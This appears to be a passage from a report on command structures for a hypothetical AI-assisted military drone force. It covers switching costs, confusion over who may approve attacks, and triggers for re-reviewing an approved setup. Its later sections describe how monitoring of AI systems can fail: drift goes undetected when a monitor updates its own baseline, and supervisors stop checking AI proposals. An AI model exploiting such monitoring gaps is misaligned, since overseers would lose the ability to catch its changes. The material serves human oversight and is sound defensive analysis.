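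Spreading decisions widely doesn't always help a group adapt. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* describes an experiment with 1,620 people that provides evidence that a centralized network can help a group abandon an answer that used to be right. People at the edge of such a network share less directly with one another, so they have fewer chances to persuade each other to keep the old answer. In a drone force, this might matter when launchers that have always used the woods move to a town.

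### What switching costs

The invented scores imply a limit on how often a force should switch architectures. With distributed control ruled out by the oversight standard, a force that always used the better remaining architecture would score 90, 70 and 40, an average of 66.7, which is 3.3 points more than if it always used the hierarchy. Suppose the scores measure how quickly the force does useful work, and that it does none for five minutes after each switch. Switching is then better than keeping the hierarchy only if switches are, on average, more than 100 minutes apart. If jamming started or stopped every half hour, the force would do better to keep the hierarchy.

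A force can switch less often by waiting to see whether a change lasts. For example, it might leave central control after two minutes of poor links but return only after 20 minutes of good ones. For forces that switch slowly, NATO's researchers suggest starting with the arrangement that can handle what might happen later, even if a simpler one would do for now.

Confusion over authority is more dangerous than lost time. Suppose the commander normally approves attacks, but two lieutenants take over when the link to the commander fails. If the link fails in only one direction, the commander may still receive pictures and believe the decision is theirs after a lieutenant has taken over. One might refuse an attack that the other approves, or each might assume the other is checking for civilians, so that nobody does.

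The rule for switching therefore has to state who can order a change, who may approve force afterwards, and what happens to earlier approvals. The safest arrangement is to cancel any approval that a machine has not yet acted on. This means losing some targets, but it prevents an aircraft from attacking on the authority of someone who no longer has it.

Observers can measure the confusion by stopping the trial at random moments and asking everyone separately who may approve an attack on a particular vehicle. If the commander names a lieutenant and that lieutenant names the commander, the switch has failed, even if every aircraft is working. Observers should start asking during the switch and continue until all the answers agree. The time this takes is a better estimate of the disruption caused by switching than the few seconds the software needs.

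### What would reopen the choice

Approval of an architecture should last only as long as the evidence for it still applies. Richard and colleagues recommend setting expiry conditions in advance and making somebody responsible for any remaining uncertainty. For the force of 100, the following events should reopen the choice:

- **A change in the force.** New aircraft, radios, AI models or software tools can interact with the old ones in ways that earlier trials did not cover. Richard and colleagues quote the warning that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents."
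- **A change in the opponent.** A jammer that reaches twice as far may turn degraded links into lost ones, and so change which architecture is best.
- **A failed prediction.** If decisions in service take 60 seconds when the corrected model assumed 45, the limit of 26 aircraft for one lieutenant falls to 20, with no time to spare.
- **A breach of the oversight standard.** One attack outside the commander's limits, or an abort order that does not arrive in time, should be enough.
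- **An expiry date.** Somebody should have to renew the approval even if nothing seems to have changed.

The last condition matters because an AI system can change while its version number stays the same. For example, its memory may accumulate guesses that it later treats as facts. Richard and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to keep a frozen copy of the system as approved, regularly give it a sample of the inputs that the system in service receives, and compare their answers. A fixed copy helps to detect slow change, which a monitor can miss if it keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour. Nobody has yet established how large a difference should trigger a new review, so the first thresholds will be guesses that need checking.

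Supervisors can change too. Suppose supervisors who used to refuse one proposal in 20 now approve 60 in a row. The chance of this would be less than 5% if neither their habits nor the quality of the proposals had changed. The software may have improved, or the supervisors may have stopped checking the proposals. Testing them with a new set of planted errors would show which. Until the results are in, the commander can have a second person review every proposed attack.
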